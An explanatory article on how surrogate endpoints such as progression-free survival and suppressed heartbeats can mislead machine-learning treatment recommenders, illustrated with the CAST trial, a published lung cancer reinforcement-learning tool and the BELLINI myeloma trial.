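# Surrogate endpoints and outcome mismatch in machine-learning treatment recommendation

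## What a surrogate endpoint is and how it enters a treatment model

A treatment recommender is a model that takes a patient's data and outputs a preferred treatment or a ranking of treatments. To build one with machine learning, developers pick an outcome recorded for past patients, fit a model that predicts it under each available treatment, and program the software to recommend the treatment with the best prediction. The outcome they pick is often not the one that patients and doctors care about most. A patient with cancer may want to live longer, or to live without constant nausea, while the records hold the date a scan showed that the tumour had grown.

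The scan date is an example of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of an outcome that patients care about directly. Most of the vocabulary comes from drug regulators and trial statisticians, who worked with surrogates long before machine learning reached the clinic. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes a surrogate as "a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". Researchers expect a surrogate to predict a benefit or harm that it does not itself measure.

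### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes Howick's explanation that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering in which the heart stops pumping. Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that survivors with extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats, but nobody had shown whether suppressing them would save lives.

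The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this question. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), by March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had six or more extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. These patients first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable heart recorder counted their extra beats. One of the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent. Only these patients entered the main stage, where they were randomly assigned to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo.

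After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

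A doctor prescribing these drugs would have had little chance of noticing the harm, which was visible only in comparison with the placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90 percent on the drugs and 95 percent on placebo. Most of the treated patients who survived presumably had a better heart recording than before.

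Such a result is called the surrogate paradox (*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, 2025). A treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome that matters, even though the two are strongly associated. This can happen because a drug can affect survival in several ways. In *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025) separate the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate from the part that does not. Harm from the second part can outweigh any benefit from the first, and a recording of heartbeats may not detect it.

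### Outcomes, endpoints and what each leaves out

The target outcome is what a treatment decision is supposed to improve. In CAST it was survival. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group reserves the term "clinical outcome" for something that describes or reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. It defines an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically, usually with the method and timing of measurement fixed in advance. The group also classifies surrogates by the strength of their support. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data, and a company can use it to win marketing approval without further studies of the benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough clinical data, and regulators have required confirmatory trials after approval. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

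In cancer medicine the usual target is overall survival (OS), the time from the start of treatment or randomisation until death from any cause. FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guidance, treats OS as a measure of both efficacy and safety, since a drug's benefits lengthen survival and its toxicity shortens it. Progression-free survival (PFS) is the time until the cancer grows by set criteria or the patient dies, whichever comes first. A patient whose tumour grows in month six and who then lives for three more years has the same PFS as a patient who dies in month six. Nothing that happens after the growth affects PFS, including a death from late side effects. The FDA reports several drug programmes in which early endpoints such as PFS disagreed with OS. In some of them, the drug acted against the tumour, but its toxicity shortened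 survival more than that action lengthened it.

Toxicity is harm caused by a treatment. Trial staff usually grade it from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), with 3 meaning severe and 4 life-threatening. Health-related quality of life is the effect of illness and treatment on a person's symptoms, functioning and wellbeing, as the person reports it. Measuring it therefore requires patient-reported outcomes, which the FDA-NIH glossary defines as reports that come directly from the patient, without a clinician's interpretation. A dataset will reliably include symptoms such as pain and nausea only if someone asks patients about them.

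Outcome mismatch is the difference between the outcome a model optimises and the target outcome, including any part of the target that nobody recorded.

### Comparing two treatments

Researchers usually use a hazard ratio to compare survival or PFS between two groups. The hazard is the rate of events among patients who have not yet had one, and the ratio is the first group's hazard divided by the second's. If 5% of patients still free of progression progress each month on a new drug, and 10% on the old one, the hazard ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 favours the first group. If both rates stay constant, a ratio of 0.5 means the median time to the event is twice as long. That may be four months instead of two, or six years instead of three, so the ratio alone does not show how much time patients gain. The ratio is also an average over the whole group. The FDA cautions that early survival data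 can mislead when the ratio changes over time.

Randomisation means assigning treatments by chance. With enough patients, the groups resemble each other in age, severity of illness and everything nobody thought to measure, so a difference in deaths too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment.

Records of ordinary care lack this protection. Doctors choose treatments for reasons, and when those reasons also affect the outcome, the comparison is confounded. In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress (relative risk 0.59). At a hospital that never ran a trial, doctors might keep patients on a drug only if it stopped their extra beats. The patients on the drug would then mostly be those who were at lower risk to begin with, and the hospital's records would make the drug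 look safer than it was.

### How developers build a recommender

The simplest kind of recommender takes four steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical model for the CAST patients.

1. Developers assemble records. Each holds a patient's characteristics *x* (age, time since the heart attack, extra beats per hour), the treatment *a* that the patient received, and what happened afterwards.
2. They choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the heart recording after treatment shows suppression of the extra beats, and 0 if it does not.
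3. They fit a function *m*(*a*, *x*) that predicts the label for a patient *x* under treatment *a*. Each patient received only one treatment at a time, so the prediction for the alternatives has to come from similar patients who received those.
4. For a new patient, the software computes *m*(*a*, *x*) for every available treatment and recommends the one with the highest value. The result is a treatment rule, a function from patient characteristics to a treatment: *d*(*x*) = arg max over *a* of *m*(*a*, *x*).

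One of the three drugs suppressed the beats in about three out of four recruits. The model would therefore have predicted a high chance of suppression with a drug and a much lower chance without one, and recommended a drug to almost everybody. Better data or a larger network would not have changed this, because the predictions would have been right. The investigators admitted to the main stage only patients whose beats a drug had already suppressed. The model would have correctly predicted suppression in these patients, but those on encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. If the developers had used survival at ten months as the label, with the same trial records and the same four steps, the model would generally have recommended no drug.

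A surrogate most obviously enters a treatment model through the label. In systems that plan a sequence of decisions, the reward plays the label's role. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the sum of a numerical reward over many steps. Because the patient's survival is known only at the end, a designer may also reward surrogates along the way, such as a better blood pressure or laboratory value.

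The last place a surrogate can enter is the measure developers use to judge the finished model. If they train a model on suppressed beats and then test it on suppressed beats in new patients, it will do well, but the test won't measure its effect on deaths. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* concludes that developers need to judge a rule learned from a surrogate by how it performs on the primary outcome, because an association between the two outcomes is not enough.

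People have also made this mistake without a model. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47. By week six, nine patients on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. Among the patients still available for a heart recording that week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, but added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. The recordings were also a biased sample because they excluded patients who had died. A developer who drops patients with a missing surrogate value from the test set introduces the same bias, which hides more of a treatment's failures when the treatment kills more patients.

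### Three faults that need different repairs

A recommender can give bad advice because the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the target. CAST is a clear example of this fault. The investigators randomized the treatments and counted the deaths, so neither confounding nor a gap in the records is a likely explanation. Collecting more heart recordings would not have helped. Researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the target to judge whether the surrogate is reliable, and statisticians have formal tests for comparing the two.

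Sometimes nobody recorded an important outcome. A cancer dataset may contain scans and dates of death but no toxicity grades or questionnaires. Even if PFS predicted survival very well in that dataset, the resulting recommendation could be wrong for a patient who would give up a few weeks of life to avoid months of severe side effects. Reanalysis cannot recover the missing outcomes, so somebody has to collect them, or the doctor and patient have to weigh them themselves, knowing that the model's recommendation doesn't account for them.

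Confounding is a different problem from outcome mismatch. A model may be trained on overall survival, with every death recorded, and still recommend the worse of two drugs because doctors tended to give that drug to fitter patients. Changing the label would not correct this error. Correcting it requires randomised data or a statistical adjustment for the reasons behind the doctors' choices, and the adjustment works only to the extent that the records contain those reasons.

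A model can have more than one of these faults, and trying to fix one can mean having to deal with another. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) proposes learning better surrogates from observational data, as functions of measurements taken after treatment. A researcher who does this must make assumptions strong enough to deal with confounding in that data and show that the learned surrogate also works in future experiments.

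### Why developers use surrogates anyway

The usual reason for using a surrogate endpoint is that the outcome of interest takes too long to observe. Le Coent and colleagues note that showing a gain in overall survival (OS) requires long follow-up, which makes a trial more expensive. The FDA wants OS as the primary endpoint where feasible but accepts that the wait may be impractical in slow-growing cancers or where existing drugs already give long survival. The problem is even harder in nutrition research, according to *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, because few participants can keep to a prescribed diet for long enough to develop heart disease.

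Developers also use surrogates because the trials that supply their data do. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that 49 percent of the pivotal trials behind new drug indications approved in the United States between 2002 and 2012 used a surrogate as the primary endpoint. Most pivotal trials enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less, so a model trained on such a trial has few deaths to learn from.

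The number of events matters more for a recommender than for a trial, because the model has to estimate how treatments compare for particular kinds of patient, not only on average. The final CAST analysis of encainide and flecainide included 89 deaths among 1,498 patients. If those deaths were divided by age, sex and heart function, many groups would contain one or none. A heart recording, by contrast, gives a count of extra heartbeats for every patient who wears the device. PFS has a similar advantage, since it counts progressions as well as deaths. Extra heartbeats were also very sensitive to flecainide, and Fleming and Powers (2012) observe that sensitivity to the intervention usually dominates the choice of endpoint, because a sensitive endpoint allows a smaller, shorter trial and makes a positive result more likely.

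Hospital records can also miss deaths. A patient's record may stop when they move away, change hospital or die at home, and these cases can look the same unless the records are linked to a death register. In trials, the FDA asks sponsors to follow all randomised participants for survival, including those who stop treatment, and to plan in advance how to keep in touch with them. Developers who work from routine records rarely have comparable follow-up.

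Even when every death is recorded, survival may reflect more than one treatment, because patients whose cancer grows often switch to another drug, sometimes the one the other group was taking. PFS is measured only until the tumour grows, usually before the next drug begins, so it more closely reflects the effect of the treatment being compared.

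## Lung cancer: choosing a drug by progression-free survival

*Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Bozcuk, Sert and colleagues, 2025) describes a free web application built by oncologists in Turkey. A doctor enters a patient's age, mutation and other clinical details, and the software recommends a type of drug. The oncologists trained it to maximise progression-free survival because their records often did not show whether a patient had died.

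### EGFR inhibitors and their generations

The epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) is a protein on the cell surface that relays growth signals. In some non-small cell lung cancers, the most common form of the disease, a mutation keeps the receptor constantly active. The usual mutations are a deletion in a part of the gene called exon 19 and a single substitution in exon 21 called L858R. EGFR inhibitors are tablets that block the receptor's signal. In the trials that *Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reviews, median progression-free survival ranged from 8.0 to 13.1 months on the older inhibitors, compared with 4.6 to 6.9 months on chemotherapy.

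The first-generation drugs, gefitinib and erlotinib, bind reversibly to the receptor, while the second-generation drugs, afatinib and dacomitinib, bind irreversibly. Researchers expected irreversible binding to suppress the signal for longer, according to *First- and Second-Generation EGFR-TKIs Are All Replaced to Osimertinib*. Both generations also block the normal receptor in healthy tissue, and *Molecular and Clinical Features of EGFR-TKI-Associated Lung Injury* lists rash, diarrhoea and inflamed nail folds as their most common side effects.

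Osimertinib, a third-generation drug, largely spares the normal receptor. It also works against T790M, a further mutation that makes tumours resistant to the older drugs. About half of patients whose cancer grows on an older drug develop T790M, according to *Overall Survival with Osimertinib in Untreated, EGFR-Mutated Advanced NSCLC* (Ramalingam, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2020). A doctor can therefore start with osimertinib, or start with an older drug and save osimertinib for patients whose tumours acquire T790M.

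### From 481 patients to a one-year label

Bozcuk and colleagues collected the records of 481 patients with advanced, EGFR-mutant lung cancer treated at 14 centres between 2013 and 2024. They excluded 163 (34 percent) because of missing data or inadequate follow-up, leaving 318. They say they chose PFS over OS because a considerable proportion of the records did not document death, a reason unrelated to how well PFS serves as a surrogate for OS.

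Statisticians can often work with incomplete death records. In FLAURA, the randomised trial reported by Ramalingam and colleagues, they counted a patient with unknown status only up to the last date the patient was known to be alive. This method assumes that patients who drop out of the records face the same risk of death as those who stay. That assumption is false if patients disappear from the records because they have died, which can easily happen in routine care. In FLAURA, staff checked on survival every six weeks after a patient's cancer had grown.

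The Turkish data would have provided limited information about survival even if every death had been recorded. Median follow-up was 16.5 months, while patients who started on an older drug in FLAURA lived for a median of 31.8 months, so many of the 318 patients in the Turkish data were probably still alive when their follow-up ended.

Choosing PFS did not solve the problem of missing deaths either, because PFS also counts death as an event. Suppose a patient dies at home in month five, with no scan showing tumor growth and no record of the death. Bozcuk and colleagues required at least a year of follow-up for anyone without a recorded progression or death, so they would have excluded this patient. If a scan had shown growth in month five, they would have kept the patient and counted the drug as having failed. They also excluded everyone with less than a month of follow-up, which could remove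 patients who died within weeks of starting treatment.

The team then reduced PFS to a yes-or-no label for whether the patient went a year or more without progression or death. The label was yes in 122 cases and no in 196. A tumour that grew in month two counts the same as one that grew in month eleven, and 13 months without growth count the same as 40. The label also depends on when doctors order scans, and Bozcuk and colleagues describe no common scanning schedule for the 14 centres.

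Because the two groups differed in size, the team added 74 artificial patients to the smaller one. They used SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which takes a real patient, finds similar patients with the same outcome and creates a new case with values between theirs. Each group then had 196 cases, for a total of 392. The team used 353 of these, or 90 percent, for training.

If the split was random, about seven of the 39 remaining cases were artificial, and the team may have blended them from the records of real patients in the training set. A model will tend to do better on such cases than on new patients. The usual precaution is to set the test patients aside first and add artificial cases only to the training data. Artificial cases also add no new evidence about the drugs, because no real patient took the drug and had the recorded outcome.

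### Four actions and an adjusted reward

The model chooses among four actions, each combining a generation of drug with a line of treatment. First-line treatment is the first drug therapy a patient receives for advanced disease, and later lines follow when it fails. The table gives the number of patients in each category and the model's average score, called a Q value.

| Action | Meaning | Patients | Mean Q value (standard deviation) |
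|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First line, first-generation drug | 202 | 14.0 (1.0) |
| 1 | First line, second- or third-generation drug | 47 | 14.1 (1.0) |
| 2 | Later line, first-generation drug | 15 | 13.5 (1.0) |
| 3 | Later line, second- or third-generation drug | 54 | 14.7 (1.2) |

Bozcuk and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in a patient's characteristics and outputs a Q value for each action. A Q value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. In each of 50,000 training steps, the program picks an action for a patient, receives a reward, and adjusts the network so that the action's Q value moves towards that reward plus a discounted estimate of the rewards to come. To try different actions, the program chooses each one with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*τ*). A high *τ* makes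 the choice almost random, and a low *τ* makes the program nearly always take the action with the highest Q value.

Researchers developed this method for sequences of decisions, but each record here contains only one, the choice of a patient's first EGFR inhibitor. Each record also gives an outcome only for the drug the patient took, and Bozcuk and colleagues do not explain how the program sets the reward when it picks a different one.

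They explain that they adjusted the reward points to favor second- and third-generation drugs because earlier research had linked these drugs to longer PFS. They do not publish the points, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose the program earns one point if a patient stays progression-free for a year, plus a bonus of *b* points for choosing a newer drug. With one decision per patient, the Q value of the older drug is the chance of staying progression-free on it, *p*(old), and the Q value of the newer drug is *p*(new) + *b*. The program recommends the newer drug whenever *p*(new) is greater than *p*(old) − *b*. With a bonus of 0.1, it would recommend the newer drug to a patient with a 45 percent chance of staying progression-free on that drug and a 50 percent chance on the older one.

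Using trial results to steer a model trained on 318 patients is acceptable in principle and may well improve the advice. But Bozcuk and colleagues also present the model's preference for newer drugs as agreement with guidelines and randomised trials. They had rewarded that preference with a bonus, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the patients. PFS was their reason for awarding the bonus, so the bonus also brings in PFS a second time.

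The line of treatment creates a different problem because the doctor cannot choose it. Any drug given to an untreated patient is a first-line treatment. When the team ignored the line, the model most often chose action 3, a newer drug in a later line. Taken literally, this would mean giving chemotherapy first and the inhibitor later, contrary to the trials that found longer PFS with the inhibitor. The team therefore separated first-line from later-line patients, so the choice is between actions 0 and 1 for the first group and between actions 2 and 3 for the second.

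Comparisons across lines are also unreliable because all 318 patients eventually took an EGFR inhibitor. The 69 who took it in a later line had therefore survived their earlier treatment. People who died during chemotherapy are missing from the data, and there can be many of them. Among patients in FLAURA who had either started a second treatment or died, about 30 percent had died without starting one. PFS for later-line patients is also measured from the start of the inhibitor, so it excludes the months they spent on chemotherapy.

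### What the AUC and the Q values measure

Bozcuk and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.80 for the reinforcement-learning model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who stayed progression-free than to one who did not. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The best of 15 simpler models, an ensemble of decision trees, had a lower AUC (0.73) but a higher F1 score (0.65 against 0.60). The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. The team chose the reinforcement-learning model for its higher AUC, which they interpret as a better ranking of treatment recommendations.

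This kind of AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a doctor needs a ranking of treatments for one patient. A model could reach 0.80 by learning that fit patients with few metastases do well on any drug, which would not help a doctor decide which drug to prescribe. Bozcuk and colleagues also do not report how they turned four Q values into the single score that an AUC requires, or which patients they used to calculate the AUC. If they used the 39 cases outside the training set, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.94, which includes the simpler model's 0.73.

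In the later-line group, the newer drugs' Q values are on average 1.2 points higher than those of the older drugs. For untreated patients the difference is 0.1 points, a tenth of the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between patients, not how uncertain the estimates are, so a difference this small is not necessarily noise. The newer drug might score 0.1 points higher for every patient. Checking this would require the differences within patients and a measure of their uncertainty, and the published averages include neither.

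A doctor also cannot translate the points into anything a patient would recognise. A Q value of 14.7 depends on reward points that the team adjusted by hand, and it does not correspond to a number of months or a probability. If the bonus for newer drugs was larger than 0.1 points, it could account for the whole first-line difference.

A more informative check would compare the outcomes of patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment with those of similar patients who did not. This is an example of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a new treatment rule's performance from records of patients treated under other rules. Bozcuk and colleagues report no such comparison, which would have been difficult with their data because few patients took the newer drugs.

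### How many patients took a newer drug

The published figures give three different totals for the few patients who started on second- or third-generation drugs. The counts by drug name are 233 patients on erlotinib, 27 on gefitinib, 45 on afatinib, 10 on osimertinib and 3 on dacomitinib. The last three drugs are second- or third-generation, which makes 58 patients. The rows that divide the same patients by generation and line of treatment give 47 and 54, or 101 in total. The rows that divide them by generation and mutation give 108, but all the rows in that set add up to 312 patients instead of 318.

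Bozcuk and colleagues do not explain the gap. Some patients may have taken erlotinib first and a newer drug later, with different rows recording different drugs, but every row is supposed to describe the initial drug. The gap matters because the four actions use the same categories as the rows that give 101. If the drug names are correct, at least 43 of the patients whom the program treated as taking a newer drug had started on erlotinib or gefitinib, and its comparison of drug generations would partly compare erlotinib with itself.

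Whichever count is right, the records contain little about osimertinib. Only 10 patients started on it, and the program groups them with patients on afatinib and dacomitinib. Going by the names, 45 of the 58 patients on newer drugs (78 percent) took afatinib. Whether combining these drugs is reasonable depends on how similar they are, and randomised trials have tested each against first-generation drugs.

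### What the randomised trials found

FLAURA compared osimertinib with gefitinib or erlotinib in 556 patients. ARCHER 1050 compared dacomitinib with gefitinib in 452 patients. *Updated Overall Survival in a Randomized Study Comparing Dacomitinib with Gefitinib* (Mok, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports its later results. LUX-Lung 7, a smaller, exploratory trial, compared afatinib with gefitinib in 319 patients. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors* summarises its findings. All three trials enrolled patients with no earlier treatment for advanced disease.

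| Trial | Newer drug | Median PFS in months, newer v older (hazard ratio) | Median OS in months, newer v older (hazard ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | Osimertinib | 18.9 v 10.2 (0.46) | 38.6 v 31.8 (0.80) |
| ARCHER 1050 | Dacomitinib | 14.7 v 9.2 (0.59) | 34.1 v 27.0 (0.75) |
| LUX-Lung 7 | Afatinib | 11.0 v 10.9 (0.73) | 27.9 v 24.5 (0.86, not significant) |

FLAURA gives the clearest support for a newer drug. Osimertinib nearly doubled median PFS and added 6.8 months to median survival. Side effects of grade 3 or higher occurred in 42 percent of patients on osimertinib and 47 percent of those on the older drugs, even though the osimertinib group spent almost twice as long on treatment. Patients on osimertinib had severe rash less often (1 percent against 7 percent) but had changes in the heart's electrical rhythm more often (13 percent against 5 percent), though few of these changes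 were severe. The survival result is less certain than the PFS result because the confidence interval for its hazard ratio extends almost to 1 (p = 0.046). An early analysis, done when only a quarter of the patients had died, gave a more favorable hazard ratio of 0.63.

Osimertinib reduced the hazard of progression or death by 54 percent but the hazard of death by only 20 percent. This is partly because 31 percent of the patients who started on an older drug received osimertinib next, and Ramalingam and colleagues think this probably lengthened survival in that group. This is useful to a doctor because the trial compared starting with osimertinib against keeping it for later, which progression-free survival largely misses.

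The gap between PFS and OS looks wider in some subgroups. Osimertinib improved PFS in every prespecified subgroup, but the hazard ratio for death was 1.00 both in Asian patients and in patients with the L858R mutation. A recommender trained on PFS would recommend osimertinib for these patients, while one trained on OS might predict no difference between treatments. The confidence intervals are wide (0.71 to 1.40 for L858R), and Ramalingam and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to settle questions about subgroups. In ARCHER 1050, patients with L858R seemed to benefit most, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.67, so the mutation is not a reliable sign that a drug will fail to improve survival.

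Bozcuk and colleagues report that their model identified groups of patients who would go longer without progression on a first-generation drug, and they call this a novel finding that randomised trials had not observed. But FLAURA's investigators looked for differences between subgroups and found a consistent PFS benefit with osimertinib. Doctors' reasons for choosing a drug, or errors in the drug categories, could easily produce such groups in 318 records.

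In ARCHER 1050, median survival was also seven months longer on dacomitinib than on gefitinib, but patients on dacomitinib had more side effects. Diarrhoea affected 88 percent of them, compared with 56 percent on gefitinib, and 14 percent had a severe acne-like rash, which nobody on gefitinib had. Doctors lowered the dose because of side effects for 67 percent of patients on dacomitinib and 8 percent on gefitinib. According to *Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, 63 percent of patients on dacomitinib had a side effect of grade 3 or 4, compared with 41 percent on gefitinib. Overall quality of life held steady on dacomitinib and improved slightly on gefitinib, though Mok and colleagues do not consider the improvement clinically meaningful.

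The survival result also has a statistical weakness. The investigators planned to test PFS, then the share of tumours that shrank, then OS, stopping at the first failure. The second test failed, so they could not formally test OS. They also excluded patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, who make up 37 percent of the Turkish data.

The ARCHER 1050 report shows how badly a comparison within patient records can mislead. Patients whose doctors lowered their dose of dacomitinib lived for a median of 42.5 months, compared with 20.7 months for those who stayed on the full dose. Mok and colleagues caution against concluding that a lower dose works better. Patients who respond well stay on the drug for longer, so they have more time to develop side effects that require a lower dose. A recommender trained on these records to choose a dose would probably recommend the low dose to everybody.

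LUX-Lung 7 offers the least support for choosing a newer drug by PFS. The PFS hazard ratio of 0.73 was statistically significant, but the medians differed by only 0.1 months, so the benefit lay elsewhere on the curve. Afatinib may have lengthened survival, but the trial did not establish this, because the confidence interval Mok and colleagues quote for the survival hazard ratio runs from 0.66 to 1.12. The main severe side effects of afatinib were diarrhoea (12.5 percent) and rash (9.4 percent). On gefitinib, the most common was raised liver enzymes (8.8 percent), and 3.1 percent of patients had a severe rash. About 6 percent of patients in each group stopped treatment because of side effects.

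Three trials are too few to establish whether PFS predicts OS, a question discussed in the multiple myeloma case. They do show that "second- or third-generation" is a poor category for a recommendation. A doctor who receives this advice would probably prescribe osimertinib, which was already the preferred drug in American guidelines in 2019. The advice would often be sound, but the evidence supporting it is FLAURA, not 10 patients in the Turkish records. If osimertinib were unavailable, the same advice could lead the doctor to prescribe afatinib, which has weaker survival evidence and causes worse diarrhoea.

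The model recommends newer drugs most strongly for patients who have already had chemotherapy, but the randomised evidence for these patients is more limited. *Second-line Treatment of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a pooled analysis of dacomitinib and erlotinib in this group. Median PFS was 14.6 months on dacomitinib and 9.6 months on erlotinib, and median OS was 26.6 and 23.2 months respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and patients in the underlying trials had more rash and digestive side effects on dacomitinib.

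### Limits and validation

Bozcuk and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity is important in choosing a treatment and that their study did not report it. Without toxicity data, the model cannot account for the difference between a drug like osimertinib, which caused severe side effects no more often than the older drugs in FLAURA, and one like dacomitinib, which caused them considerably more often. The other limitations they list are the small sample, with few patients on osimertinib, the risk of confounding in retrospective data, and the use of PFS. They describe the application as experimental and leave the decision with the doctor.

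As a remedy, they propose a larger, prospective study with longer follow-up, OS as the primary endpoint and a better balance between the generations of drugs. They also plan to work with clinical partners to test the tool's performance, ease of use and effect on doctors' decisions. No such study appears to have followed.

Any validation would now have to include treatments the application does not offer. *Targeting Classical EGFR Mutations in Lung Cancer* reports that in FLAURA2, a later randomised trial, patients who took osimertinib with chemotherapy lived a median of 47.5 months, compared with 37.6 months on osimertinib alone. One in five patients on the combination had severe anaemia.

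## Multiple myeloma: longer progression-free survival with more deaths

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. Many myeloma cells depend on the protein BCL-2 to survive, and the drug venetoclax blocks this protein. In the randomised BELLINI trial, venetoclax nearly doubled median progression-free survival (PFS), but at the first analysis it had also doubled the hazard of death.

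### The BELLINI trial

*Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 291 patients at 90 hospitals in 16 countries between July 2016 and October 2017. The patients had already had one to three treatments for myeloma. All of them received two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone; 194 also took venetoclax every day, and 97 took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had which tablet, and an independent committee judged when the cancer had progressed.

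The FDA (2019) analysed the results after a median follow-up of about 18 months. Median PFS was 22.4 months on venetoclax and 11.5 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.63). The myeloma shrank substantially in 82 percent of patients on venetoclax and 68 percent on placebo, and a sensitive test found no remaining myeloma cells in 13.4 percent and 1.0 percent, respectively. But 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21 percent), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11 percent). The hazard ratio for death was 2.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.04 to 3.94. In March 2019 the agency stopped enrolment in BELLINI and in other trials of venetoclax for myeloma.

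Infections account for much of the early difference in deaths. The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* reports that 13 patients on venetoclax and one on placebo died during treatment or within 30 days of their last dose. Eight of the 13 deaths involved an infection (five sepsis, three pneumonia). Nobody on placebo died of an infection. Myeloma was the most common cause of later deaths in both groups.

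PFS counts deaths as well as progressions, but it still improved because progression was much more common than early death. About half of the placebo group, or 48 patients, had progressed or died by 11.5 months. The 13 early deaths among the 194 patients given venetoclax were too few to cancel out the delay in progression that the drug produced in the rest.

The usual summaries of toxicity would not have revealed the problem either. Side effects of grade 3 or higher occurred in 87 percent of patients in each group, and serious infections in 28 percent of patients on venetoclax and 27 percent on placebo, but infections were more often fatal on venetoclax. Kumar and colleagues report that 30 percent of patients on venetoclax and 8 percent on placebo had a severe shortage of neutrophils, white cells that fight bacteria. This shortage may have made infections harder to survive.

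The difference in deaths narrowed over time. The middle row of the table comes from *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, and the death counts in the last row come from *Final Overall Survival Results from BELLINI, a Phase 3 Study of Venetoclax*.

| Median follow-up | Deaths on venetoclax | Deaths on placebo | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 months | 41 (21%) | 11 (11%) | 2.03 |
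| 28.6 months | 64 (33%) | 24 (25%) | 1.46 |
| 45.6 months | 78 (40%) | 36 (37%) | 1.19 |

Between the first and last analyses, 37 of the remaining 153 patients on venetoclax died (24 percent), compared with 25 of 86 on placebo (29 percent). Slower progression may have begun to save lives, or the early deaths may have removed the frailest patients from the venetoclax group. The final confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 1.77, so the trial does not establish that venetoclax shortens survival over four years. It provides no evidence of longer survival either, despite a PFS hazard ratio of 0.58. Kumar and colleagues advise against using the drug in the general population of patients with relapsed myeloma.

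### The t(11;14) subgroup and CANOVA

In some patients, chromosomes 11 and 14 have exchanged pieces in the myeloma cells, a change called t(11;14). These cells tend to depend heavily on BCL-2, so there was a biological reason to expect venetoclax to work better against them. In BELLINI, median PFS was 36.8 months for the 20 such patients on venetoclax and 9.3 months for the 15 on placebo. The 2021 conference abstract gives a hazard ratio of 0.12, while *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Cortese, 2025) gives 0.17 from the later journal article.

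The hazard ratio for death in this subgroup was 0.61 (confidence interval 0.16 to 2.32), so the data are compatible with either a large survival benefit or a doubling of the hazard. The abstract describes the balance of benefit and risk as favourable for patients with t(11;14) or high BCL-2. Among patients with neither feature, the hazard ratio was 1.38 (0.84 to 2.27), which is also inconclusive.

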